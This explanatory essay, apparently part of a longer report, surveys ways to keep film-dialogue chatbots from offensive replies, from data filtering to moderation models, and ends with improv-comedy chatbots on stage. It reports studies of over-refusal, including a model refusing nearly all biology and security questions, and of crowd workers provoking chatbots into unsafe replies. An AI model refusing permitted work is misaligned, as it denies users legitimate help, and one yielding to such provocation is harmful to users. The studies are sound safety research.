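When Longpre and colleagues filtered out toxic text more strictly, their models became less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognising it and at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Some of the loss in question answering may come from having less text. But when they instead deleted the least toxic 8% of the pages, question answering improved by 1.7%, and the resulting models were the best at recognising toxic text.

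A chatbot needs that ability too. If it can't tell that a user's remark is bigoted, it may agree with it.

Quality filters keep text that resembles Wikipedia, books or other well-edited writing, but they don't solve the problem of offensive content. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, these filters improved question answering but made the models produce more toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that word lists or classifiers had flagged as harmful. Well-written insults in film scripts would probably pass such filters too.

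### Leaving out older films

OpenSubtitles records release years, so a developer can easily drop every film made before, say, 1970. This would remove few lines, because most of the material is recent, and it would slightly raise the proportion of swearing. It would also do little to weaken the association between men and high-status jobs. In the Hollywood films that Khadilkar and colleagues studied, that association depended far more on genre than on the film's age, so dropping action films would do more good.

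Release years are also an imperfect guide to the age of the dialogue, since some translated subtitles are much newer than the films.

A better argument for a cut-off is that language itself goes out of date. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from various years. Scores fell by an average of about 0.4 points for each year between the training text and the test text. They fell whether the test text was older or newer than the training text, but more steeply when it was newer. Further training on examples from the same year as the test did not make up for the loss.

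These results cover only nine years of web text, so they can't show how much training on a film from 1935 would hurt a chatbot today. The effect almost disappeared in a model with only 20 million parameters, which suggests it may matter less for small chatbots. A cut-off would also make the chatbot less useful to people who want to talk about the past, because it would have seen less of how people used to speak.

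### Swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation balances a dataset without deleting anything. For every pair that contains a gendered word, the developer adds a copy with the gender reversed. For example, the developer would add "I won't have a man navigating my ship" to match "I won't have a woman navigating my ship", so a model can no longer learn from these lines that women in particular shouldn't navigate ships. However, the copy adds a second unpleasant remark to the dataset.

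Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020), in *Does Gender Matter?*, tested this method, which they call counterpart data augmentation, on a chatbot trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. They count a chatbot as fair to two groups if its replies get the same average score for both:

average score of replies to male versions = average score of replies to female versions

To check this, they took 300,000 messages and made two versions of each, for example with "he" in one and "she" in the other. They gave both versions to the chatbot and used a classifier to find offensive replies. The original chatbot gave offensive replies to 36.8% of the male versions and 40.1% of the female ones. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they calculated:

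Z = (male average − female average) / √(male variance / n + female variance / n)

Here *n* is 300,000 and the variance measures how widely the scores are spread. The denominator is about 0.13 percentage points, the size of difference that chance would typically produce. The observed gap of 3.3 points is about 27 times larger.

The swapped copies increased the training data to 4.2 million exchanges. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no extra data, called word embedding regularisation. It changes the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

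new loss = usual loss + k × sum of the distances between the vectors of paired words

Training now pulls the vectors of "he" and "she" together, and does the same for "husband" and "wife" and the other pairs on the list. The constant *k*, which the researchers set to 0.5, determines how strongly each pair is pulled together.

| Chatbot | Offensive replies to male versions | Offensive replies to female versions | Gap |
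|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 40.1% | 3.3 points |
| With swapped copies | 35.8% | 37.3% | 1.5 points |
| With paired vectors pulled together | 23.0% | 23.0% | 0 |

Swapping words more than halved the gap, though the remaining gap was too large to be due to chance. The swaps barely made the chatbot less offensive overall, as we should expect from a method that spreads insults more evenly instead of removing them.

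Pulling the vectors together made the male and female figures identical on every measure, so the chatbot was probably giving the same reply to both versions. Liu and colleagues warn that this may make replies less varied. A chatbot that doesn't distinguish "husband" from "wife" may also get the sex of a user's partner wrong.

Both methods depend on the list of word pairs. Liu and colleagues' list changes "governor" to "matron" and "bachelor" to "spinster", so a film line about the governor of Texas would gain a copy about the matron of Texas. For race, they paired standard English with supposed equivalents in African-American English, such as "very good" with "supafly". Swapping these words removed the racial gap in offensive replies, but such a list captures little of how Black users write.

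Khadilkar and colleagues almost removed the job stereotypes from their subtitles by swapping pronouns. This is some evidence that the method would work on film dialogue, although they didn't train a chatbot on the result. But swapping words can't add conversations that films left out. Changing "he" to "she" in a conversation between two men changes who they are talking about, but the speakers are still men unless their names and the details of the scene change too.

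### Replacing an offensive reply

A developer could also keep the context and replace only the unsafe reply. Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024) did this with about 11,000 short exchanges in *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*. A classifier identified the unsafe replies, and a search program replaced each with a safe reply from elsewhere in the collection. The researchers compared searching for replies that shared words with the context and searching for replies with a similar meaning. Three people then judged 50 exchanges from each version.

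| Version of the dataset | Unsafe replies out of 50 | Relevant replies out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 to 16 | 45 to 49 |
| Replacements that share words | 5 or 6 | 35 to 39 |
| Replacements with a similar meaning | 6 or 7 | 43 to 47 |

Both searches cut the number of unsafe replies by more than half without shrinking the dataset, but matching shared words was a poor way to find relevant replies. In one exchange, a parent said the father of her four children had to leave the home because of abuse. The word search chose a reply about owning two pairs of shoes and a full face mask, because both texts contained the word "full". The search by meaning chose advice to get help and focus on the children.

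Ajayi and colleagues say that most of the unsafe replies in the revised versions gave medical advice, so the method may be better at removing insults than the totals suggest. With only 50 exchanges per version, the differences in safety between the two searches are too small to show that either is safer.

In a film dataset, this method could replace Crane's "Not for your kind" with a polite answer from another hotel scene. The developer would still have to find Crane's line first, so the method would miss the same kinds of lines as a classifier filter.

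### Keeping the lines but labelling them

A developer can keep an old or rude line and put a label such as "1930s" or "hostile" in front of its context. The model then learns P(reply | context, label) rather than P(reply | context). When the chatbot is in use, the developer sets the label to "polite" or "2020s".

The best evidence that this works on film dialogue is Niu and Bansal's chatbot, whose politeness changed markedly with the label.

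If the classifier labels a hostile line as polite, the model can learn to use it in polite replies. Suppose "Not for your kind" is the reply in three of 100 hotel scenes, and the classifier labels two of them hostile and the third polite. One of the 98 replies labelled polite is then still Crane's line, so a model that matches the proportions would use it in about 1% of its replies under that label. Wrongly labelling a harmless line as hostile does less harm than filtering it out, because the line stays in the dataset and the model can still learn from its words.

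In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ways to reduce toxicity in a language model, including two kinds of label. One kind gave each text's toxicity score, and the other stated in words whether the text was toxic. Perspective then scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. On prompts about social groups, the average score was 41 for an ordinary model, 22 with numerical labels and 19 with labels in words. On prompts chosen because they tend to lead to toxic text, the labels hardly helped, with scores of 31, 28 and 30 in the same order.

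Nobody seems to have tested labels for a film's era. They would take little work to add and could let users choose an old-fashioned style. But a release year doesn't show whether a particular line is kind or cruel, and a chatbot set to "2010s" could still repeat a slur from *Django Unchained*. Era labels would have to be combined with labels for tone.

### Do filters silence the people they should protect?

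Filtering also removes the speech of minorities and discussion of prejudice, which is the most serious objection to it. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list disproportionately removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of any other identity they examined.

The Production Code kept gay characters off the screen for decades, so a film dataset may have few scenes with them, and a crude filter would delete some of those. It could also delete lines that oppose prejudice, such as the "Black Power" slogans that one of von Boguszewski and colleagues' classifiers mistook for hate speech.

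Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, investigated how this happens. They tested several ways to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic. The one closest to filtering gave the model further training on comments that people had labelled as non-toxic, while the others acted as the model wrote its reply. The researchers then measured the models' perplexity on harmless tweets:

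perplexity = e^(loss / number of words)

A high perplexity means that a model gives the words of a text low probability on average. In the hotel example, Crane's four-word line had a total loss of about 3.5, so its perplexity was e^(3.5/4), or about 2.4. The model's average uncertainty at each word was equivalent to a choice between about 2.4 equally likely words.

Albert Xu and colleagues measured how several methods changed models' perplexity on harmless tweets. Each of these methods raised it more for tweets in African-American English, or tweets that mentioned minorities, than for tweets in the English typical of white users. One of the reply-time methods doubled perplexity for tweets in the English typical of white users but more than quadrupled it for tweets that mentioned minorities. People also judged the models' continuations of tweets in African-American English to be worse, and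 all the treated models tended to change the subject.

Researchers attribute bias in abuse detectors to their labeled training data. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a program trained on them learns to associate words like "gay" and "Muslim" with abuse. A filter for film dialogue trained on such data would make the same mistakes.

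*Classist Tools* (Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence about social class. It collected 95,000 utterances from 19 films and series and recorded the class and race of the main characters. In American shows about Black characters, average perplexity was 329 when the characters were lower-class and 260 when they were middle- or upper-class. The pattern was less simple in shows about white characters, where upper-class characters scored 302 and lower-class ones 275.

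In the same study, grammar-correction programs altered lower-class speech more often and sometimes changed its meaning. One program turned "off the skag", Scottish slang for giving up heroin, into "off the grid". A developer who deleted every line to which a language model assigned a low probability would probably lose a lot of dialogue from shows about poor Black characters, though Cercas Curry and colleagues did not test filters and labelled whole shows rather than individual speakers.

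Choosing a different filter can avoid some of this harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter removed from web pages. The word list that mainly caught pornography removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective removed almost equal shares, 0.13% for women and 0.11% for men. The gap needs careful interpretation because the Western women whom the filters removed most often were pornographic actors, and a developer may be happy to lose those pages.

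The objection therefore applies most strongly to crude lists and classifiers that nobody has checked. A developer can count the lines a filter deletes for each group and have people who know the dialect review a sample. These checks would not save every harmless line, but they would show whether the filter removes one group's speech more often than another's.

### Can toxic text make a model safer?

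Kenneth Li and colleagues deliberately added toxic text when training language models, combining the same clean web text with varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They reasoned that a model needs examples of toxicity to form a distinct internal representation of it. They could then use steering, a technique that shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text.

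The table shows average toxicity on prompts about social groups, again from 0 to 100.

| Training text | No correction | Instruction to be respectful | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic, as expected, but with steering it was much less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering hardly affected its ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering noticeably reduced it. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models worse again.

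This is good evidence against deleting every offensive line from the training data if developers will correct the model afterwards. It doesn't justify keeping those lines in the training data of a simple film chatbot released without correction, which corresponds to the "no correction" column. The models also had only about a billion parameters, and 4chan's abuse is much cruder than most prejudice in films.

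*Deep Ignorance (2025)* reports that filtering affects knowledge and behaviour differently. Removing text related to biological threats kept language models from learning about them, and the effect was hard to undo. Filtering out toxic text did not seem to give the same lasting protection against toxic replies. This is likely because a model can't easily work out a laboratory method it has never read about, but can build an insult from ordinary words that no filter would remove.

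## What can stop an offensive reply before the user sees it?

A developer can check the user's message, ban words while the model writes, check the finished reply, or train the model to avoid offensive replies. Among the simple chatbots of 2020, checking the finished reply worked best. A good classifier raised the share of acceptable replies to provocative users from 55% to 94%. Today's chatbots combine such checks with safety training. These safeguards are much better at stopping slurs than at stopping polite stereotypes or remarks that are offensive only because of earlier messages.

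### From message to reply

When a guest messages a hotel's film-trained booking chatbot, a classifier can first check the message for abuse. If it finds any, the program can send a prepared answer, called a fallback reply, without running the model. Otherwise the model chooses its reply one word at a time, and the program can forbid some words. The program can then check the finished reply and either send it, have the model generate another or substitute a fallback.

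Safety training can make the model unlikely to write a reply like Crane's "Not for your kind". If the model writes it anyway, only a check on the finished reply can stop it. Checking the guest's message doesn't help, because the guest said nothing wrong, and neither does banning words, because all four words are ordinary.

### Banning words while the model writes

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, compared all these kinds of safeguard on Blender, the Facebook chatbot that Baheti and colleagues also tested. This Facebook team, led by Jing Xu, is separate from the one that measured perplexity on tweets. Blender had learned mainly from Reddit, not film, so the results show how the safeguards compare but not how often a film chatbot would offend.

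The researchers banned words by making beam search discard any partial reply that contained an entry from a list. Blender stopped using the listed words, but it could still build offensive replies from permitted ones. A classifier had flagged 10.0% of its replies to Reddit comments without a ban, and still flagged 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another. The researchers did not pursue the method further.

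### Checking the finished reply

The team's standard safety classifier was trained on three sets of labelled text: about 150,000 Wikipedia comments, 8,000 offensive messages that people had written for chatbot research, and 16,000 examples from crowd workers who tried to fool an earlier classifier. It checked both the user's message and Blender's reply, and a fallback replaced the reply if the classifier flagged either as unsafe.

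Xu and colleagues wrote two kinds of fallback reply. One was a bland apology that began, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." The other changed the subject to one of 1,087 topics that they considered safe. When a user said that old people were gross, the ordinary Blender agreed, while a version with a safety classifier suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan.

Changing the subject keeps a chatbot from agreeing with a bigoted remark but doesn't challenge it. A better fallback isn't obvious. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that responded to abuse with an apology and some emotion were more enjoyable to talk to than ones that retaliated. In another study they cite, avoiding the subject while using the person's name was the most effective way to prevent further abuse.

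### Learning from people who provoke the chatbot

The training data for a classifier trained on isolated comments contains few examples of how people lead a chatbot into saying something offensive. Xu and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to hold 14-turn conversations with chatbots and try to provoke unsafe replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels.

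The resulting 5,784 conversations contained almost 79,000 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The chatbots wrote a third of the offensive messages. They replied offensively to about a third of the workers' offensive messages and to 12.9% of their safe ones.

Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers could detect. The researchers then changed the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects. After that, workers wrote fewer offensive messages but drew more offensive replies from the chatbots.

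Training on these conversations raised the classifier's F1 score for unsafe messages from 61 to 81 out of 100 on similar conversations left out of training. A version given only the latest message scored 78, so most of the improvement came from better examples of provocation rather than access to the earlier turns.

### Building the fallback into the model

A separate classifier needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove it. Xu and colleagues also tried to put the safeguard inside the model. They used a classifier to find exchanges in the training data where the last message or the reply was unsafe, and replaced those replies with a change of subject. The model then learned to change the subject by itself.

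When the message is innocent and only the reply is offensive, this method teaches the model to dodge harmless messages. In the hotel scene, it would replace "Not for your kind" with an offer to discuss something else, even though the question was only about rooms. A developer has to balance the altered exchanges against ordinary ones. When Xu and colleagues included the altered exchanges from the start of training, a classifier flagged only 0.1% of the model's replies to Reddit comments, but the model changed the subject in 97% of those replies. In politer conversations, it did so in only 0.4%.

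### Safety and engagingness

To compare the safeguards, Xu and colleagues had each chatbot continue the same 180 provocative conversations, and three people judged each reply. To measure engagingness, they showed other people one conversation with the modified chatbot and one with the ordinary Blender, and asked which chatbot they would rather talk to at length. A score of 50% means people chose the two equally often.

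| Chatbot | Acceptable replies | Preferred to ordinary Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blender | 55.0% | – |
| With the standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| With the classifier trained on provocative conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| With that classifier and one for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |
| With the sensitive-topics classifier alone | 73.3% | 37% |
| Further training to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% |
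| Trained from the start to change the subject | 68.3% | 45% |
| Further training to apologise | Not reported | 40% |

Only two of the engagingness scores, 37% and 40%, differ from 50% by more than chance would explain. The best classifiers therefore made Blender much safer without making it noticeably duller. They also rarely interrupted normal conversation. In normal chat, the classifier trained on provocative conversations triggered a change of subject in 0.3% of replies, and the standard classifier did so in 2.6%. The sensitive-topics classifier, which detected politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, did so in 8%, which may be why people disliked it.

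The safety scores have some weaknesses. The best classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of conversation used in the test. Adding the sensitive-topics classifier improved only four of 180 replies, which may be due to chance. All the judges were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that requiring several people to agree could hide offence to minorities.

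The model with built-in safety did worse than the one with a separate classifier, even though the researchers had used the same classifier to prepare the first model's training data. Even the best system missed some unsafe replies. When a worker asked Blender for its least favourite country, it answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the classifier did not block the reply.

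### Safety training since 2020

Developers now rely much more on training the model itself to reply safely. *Optimus* (2025), a study of how to keep chatbots from learning toxic replies, describes how Meta did this for the chat versions of Llama 2. Meta first trained them on provocative messages paired with safe replies, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies guide the training.

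In this method, people choose the better of two replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score that fits their choices. The usual formula is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the reward model gives "Yes, for how many nights?" a score of 2 and "Not for your kind" a score of −1. By the formula, people would prefer the first reply 1 / (1 + e^−3), or about 95%, of the time. The chatbot's training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Imitating films gives Crane's line the probability it has in the dataset, but this training makes the line less likely even if it is common there. The training only works if the people comparing replies recognise what "your kind" means.

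Meta trained a separate reward model for safety. It also instructed its chatbot to answer safely, then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed from the prompts. The chatbot learned to answer as if the instruction were always present.

Developers can also use written examples to teach a chatbot to address offensive remarks instead of changing the subject. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProsocialDialog, a training dataset of 58,137 conversations that people and an AI system produced together. Its replies to unethical, biased or toxic remarks are constructive and based on rules of thumb about good behaviour. When a user told Blender that women belong in the home, the ordinary version agreed and the version with built-in safety proposed discussing Piccadilly Circus. A chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog should instead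 learn to say what is wrong with the remark.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model behaves without the outside filters that protect users. The test conversations represent difficult cases from real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor in every text-only safety category. In tests that combined text with images, its score for hateful requests fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

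OpenAI still combines training with other safeguards. Its *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection: refusals the model has learned, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse.

### Moderation models

Separate classifiers have developed into moderation models, which are language models trained to judge messages and replies. Some developers publish theirs for others to use. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) evaluates two that the company has published.

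*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tests whether moderation models can identify harmful requests, harmful replies, and refusals. Identifying refusals prevents the common mistake of blocking them. If a user asks for a racist joke and the chatbot explains why it won't tell one, only the request is harmful, but a program that judged the whole exchange at once might block the reply.

Moderation models still make many mistakes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), the leading open model for judging finished replies averaged 77.3 out of 100 across the tests and 79.7 on the text-only ones. That model gives its verdict immediately, while a larger model that wrote out its reasoning first averaged 76.6, so making users wait for the reasoning brought no overall benefit.

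The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC 12), a research competition, tested whether such models work across languages and cultures. Mendonça and colleagues asked teams to classify chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, using open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. A reply was unsafe if it involved one of seven hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. An insult such as "You're a damned fool, Harry" would not count. The training data included the provocative conversations collected at Facebook.

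Each score is a ROC-AUC value, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen unsafe reply as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| System | Several languages | Cultural norms |
|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 0.9648 | 0.4831 |
| Team 2 | 0.8517 | 0.4830 |
| Llama Guard 3, the organisers' comparison | 0.8097 | 0.5126 |

Team 3's winning system recognised the same kinds of hazard very well in different languages. On the cultural part, which drew on norms and laws from 50 countries, all three systems did no better than guessing. The organisers suggest that extra training may have made the teams' models forget cultural knowledge that Llama Guard still had. But the cultural part has only 437 examples, so a system that guesses could easily score between about 0.45 and 0.55. The differences between the three systems therefore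 mean little.

The labels may also be partly to blame, since GPT-4o decided whether each cultural reply broke a norm and a single graduate student checked the test labels. Only two teams took part, so the contest is weak evidence of the best that moderation models could do. Still, its results suggest that a developer should not assume a classifier with a high multilingual score will detect an insult specific to one culture.

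### Offence that depends on earlier turns

Suppose a user says, "An immigrant family has moved in next door. Should I invite them to my party?" and the chatbot answers, "I wouldn't." A check on the reply alone can't detect that it is offensive. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which showing people the preceding conversation changed 38.3% of their judgments.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten systems identified toxic posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. They had GPT-4o write a comment before and after many of the posts, and used the judgments of people from the targeted group as the correct answers. OpenAI's moderation service was right about 63.6% of the whole test set but only 61.1% of the posts with added comments. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 69.7% to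 65.2%. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would have scored about 60%.

Suvarna and colleagues also ran tests on an older collection of real hate speech that people had labelled in context. OpenAI's service had an F1 score of only 14.7 out of 100, and Perspective scored 20.5. An ordinary version of Llama scored 49.7, and a version trained on the team's own data scored 53.8. The extra training added only about four points, and that version still made many errors.

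Yu and colleagues designed a stricter test, with 60 pairs of short conversations in English and Chinese. Both conversations in a pair ended with the same line, but in one the speaker was reporting or opposing something harmful, and in the other endorsing it or recruiting people for it. A detector had to judge both correctly. The best of the team's own detectors got two of the 60 pairs right, while random guessing would get about 15. Their full system had done very well at identifying types of harm on a much larger test set, so a detector can score well overall and still fail to use context. The researchers wrote and labelled the pairs themselves and describe the test as exploratory.

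Some moderation models handle whole conversations much better than others. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested models on 750 conversations that become harmful gradually, although each message looks acceptable, and on 222 ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 had a ROC-AUC of 0.695, and Qwen3Guard, a moderation model from Alibaba, had 0.997. However, the harmful and ordinary conversations came from different collections, so a classifier might tell them apart by subject or style rather than by harm. The harmful ones also covered many kinds of harm, so the scores don't show how well either model detects prejudice.

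OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intention, and reports large improvements. These tests don't measure whether the model would notice that "I wouldn't" was a prejudiced answer.

### How small risks add up

Even a safeguard that stops nearly everything leaves a noticeable risk over a long conversation. If a fraction *p* of replies is offensive and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one offensive reply among *n* is:

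P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that 0.5% of replies are offensive despite the safeguards. The chance that 20 replies in a row are acceptable is then 0.995^20, or about 0.905, so a conversation of 20 replies has about a 9.5% chance of containing an offensive one. For 100 replies, the chance is 39%. To keep the risk below 1% in a conversation of 20 replies, no more than about one reply in 2,000 could be offensive.

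In real conversations, offensive replies tend to cluster. Suppose the user is hostile in a tenth of conversations, and offensive replies occur only in those, where they make up 5% of replies. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but a conversation of 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing an offensive one if the user is hostile and no chance otherwise. Across all conversations of that length, the chance is 6.4%, compared with 9.5% if offensive replies were equally likely in every conversation.

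There is good evidence of such clustering. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public exchanges with the chatbot Grok on social media, found that a classifier flagged 366 of its replies, or 0.09%. At that rate, the formula gives a 1.8% chance of at least one flagged reply in 20. But Grok was rarely toxic without prompting, and its toxic replies mostly came when it adopted an abusive persona or copied a hostile user's tone.

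The risk can also grow during a conversation. In the Facebook experiment, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each additional message, after allowing for the type of chatbot and the worker's experience. The researchers think workers gradually discovered each chatbot's weaknesses. The average rate of unsafe replies in short, friendly conversations therefore underestimates the risk with a persistent user.

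### Three replies

Three replies that need different treatment show how the safeguards differ. The first uses an ethnic slur to insult the user. The second answers a question about a road trip with "I'd let your husband drive. Women can't read maps." The third is harmless: "My brother is gay, and his wedding was lovely." The table gives the results we would expect from the evidence, since nobody seems to have tested every safeguard on these three replies.

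| Safeguard | Ethnic slur | Polite stereotype | Harmless line with "gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the user's message | Misses it if the message was harmless | Misses it if the message was harmless | Allows it if the message was harmless |
| Word list | Blocks it if the slur is listed | Allows it | Blocks it if "gay" is listed |
| Classifier trained on separate comments | Usually blocks it | Often allows it | May block it |
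| Classifier trained on provocative conversations | Usually blocks it | More likely to block it | Less likely to block it |
| Safety training | Makes it very unlikely | Makes it less likely | Should leave it alone |
| Current moderation model | Usually blocks it | Depends on the rules it applies | Usually allows it |

The stereotype about maps is difficult partly because people disagree about what a safeguard should block. Under the DSTC 12 rules, a moderation model would have to classify the remark as hate or not, so it could detect the stereotype and still allow the reply. A developer who wants to block such remarks has to include stereotypes in the rules, which will lead to more disagreement about borderline cases.

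Replacing the third reply with a fallback can create another problem. If the chatbot changes the subject whenever a user mentions a gay brother, the user may reasonably conclude that it treats the topic as shameful.

### When safeguards block too much

Blocking or refusing harmless content is called over-refusal. In standard tests, it is less common than users' complaints might suggest, but it can be severe in a few subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, compared with 0.05% for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals mostly concerned subjects such as chemical weapons, hacking and human trafficking.

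Anthropic put stricter filters around a later model, Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. In another test, it refused about 35% of long tasks, and the filters sometimes flagged ordinary science questions as dangerous. These filters target dangerous knowledge rather than insults, but they show how much useful work a cautious classifier can block.

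One answer to the complaint is a better fallback. When the filters stopped Fable 5, another capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure that more than 95% of sessions never needed this fallback, though it also describes the filters as frustrating. A film chatbot could similarly ask the model for another reply before changing the subject.

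Developers also argue that better training can reduce both harmful replies and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still responds harmlessly to most harmful requests. These results are good evidence that safety doesn't always require more refusals.

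But avoiding needless refusals can still conflict with preventing harmful replies. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding safety instructions to the text the model receives before each conversation improved its replies.

In a single reply, an unnecessary change of subject does less harm than a slur. But this is a weak argument for caution if the unnecessary changes mostly affect the people the safeguard should protect. Suvarna and colleagues found that members of a targeted group and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of posts, and that outsiders more often called harmless posts toxic, particularly posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian readers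 saw.

Training on the judgments of the targeted groups may help a little. When tested against those groups' judgments, Llama reached 75.2% accuracy after training on their labels and 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels. The gap is small for a test of 669 posts, and training on the groups' labels was likely to have some advantage because the same kind of people labeled the test posts. Still, a developer who worries about wrongly blocking a line like the one about the gay brother's wedding can ask gay people to label examples before deciding how strict the safeguard should be.

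## What happened when a chatbot trained on a century of subtitles performed on stage?

Kory Mathewson and Piotr Mirowski, AI researchers who also perform improvised comedy, began putting chatbots on stage in 2016. Their chatbot had learned offensive lines from films, so they limited its vocabulary and later had a person choose among its replies. These measures probably kept some offensive lines from the audience, but the researchers never counted how many the chatbot wrote or how many the audience heard.

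In improvised theatre, actors make up a scene from an audience suggestion. They try to accept whatever their partner says and make sense of it, so a chatbot's odd replies can be funny. An offensive reply is riskier because the actors must respond to it immediately in front of the audience.

### Pyggy

*Humour-in-the-loop*, Mathewson's doctoral thesis (2019), describes how Mathewson built the first chatbot, Pyggy, and then worked with Mirowski on a second, A.L.Ex., which Mirowski had conceived. *Improvised Theatre Alongside Artificial Intelligences*, by Mathewson and Mirowski, explains how both worked. Pyggy used speech recognition to turn an actor's words into text, then passed the text to two programs. One gave fixed answers to certain phrases, and the other looked for a likely reply in stored dialogue. Pyggy joined the two answers and spoke them in a computer voice.

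Mathewson first collected dialogue for Pyggy through a website where anyone could chat with it. Many visitors deliberately taught it to say rude things. Little dialogue remained after cleaning, so Mathewson added the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, which the researchers call clean data. The corpus may have been cleaner than the website's conversations, but it still contained offensive lines.

Pyggy performed on 8 April 2016 at a festival run by Rapid Fire Theatre, a company in Edmonton, Canada. In a scene about a picnic, the actor asked Pyggy to promise that they were listening to each other. Pyggy replied, "For fun? Where are all your queer party friends?" Since Pyggy could only repeat stored sentences, the reply must have come from a film, a website visitor or one of the fixed answers. The same words could be affectionate between two gay friends but a sneer from somebody else, and cleaning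 the data with a word list would either keep both uses or delete both.

### A vocabulary of 50,000 words

A.L.Ex., short for Artificial Language Experiment, composed its own replies. Mathewson and Mirowski trained it on subtitles from 102,916 films dated from 1902 to early 2016, using one English subtitle file per film. They rejoined sentences that ran across subtitle blocks and wrote about a thousand rules to correct spelling. The cleaned text contained about 880 million words and punctuation marks.

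Similar programs at the time often wrote letter by letter. Mathewson and Mirowski had A.L.Ex. write whole words so that they could immediately replace or remove an offensive one. When a program writes letter by letter, "idio" could become "idiot" or "idiom", so a filter has to track the spelling and block the final "t". A program that writes whole words chooses them from a fixed list, so a developer can prevent it from writing "idiot" by taking the word off the list.

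The researchers don't say which words they removed or exactly how. The usual way is to set the probability of each banned word to zero and scale up the rest:

new P(word) = old P(word) / (1 − total P of the banned words)

Suppose that after "You're a", the model gives "genius" a probability of 0.4, "liar" 0.3, "friend" 0.2 and an ethnic slur 0.1. Banning the slur raises "genius" to 0.44, "liar" to 0.33 and "friend" to 0.22. The model can no longer produce the slur, but it is now slightly more likely to call its partner a liar.

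One later version of A.L.Ex. could read 250,000 words but write only 50,000. A chatbot needs to recognise slurs to respond sensibly to an abusive partner, and this design lets it do so without being able to say them. The 50,000 most frequent words made up 99.4% of the subtitle text. A limit based on frequency leaves out rare slurs and many spelling mistakes, but keeps common swear words unless someone removes them by hand. Like any ban on words, it also lets through offensive replies made of ordinary words, such as Crane's "Not for your kind".

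A.L.Ex. debuted in London in July 2016, and the show "did not go to plan", according to ArtsJournal's *Improv Comedy With A Robot (It Doesn't Always Work)*. Its training films included the pornographic *Deep Throat*. In the University of Alberta interview *Have you heard the one about the robot comedian*, Mathewson recalls a first show with Blueberry, a robot whose software also drew on film dialogue. Blueberry said something "pretty racy" that Mathewson thought the filter covered. He blamed the amount of "blue", or indecent, material in old film scripts, but newer films are a more likely source because swearing is more common in them.

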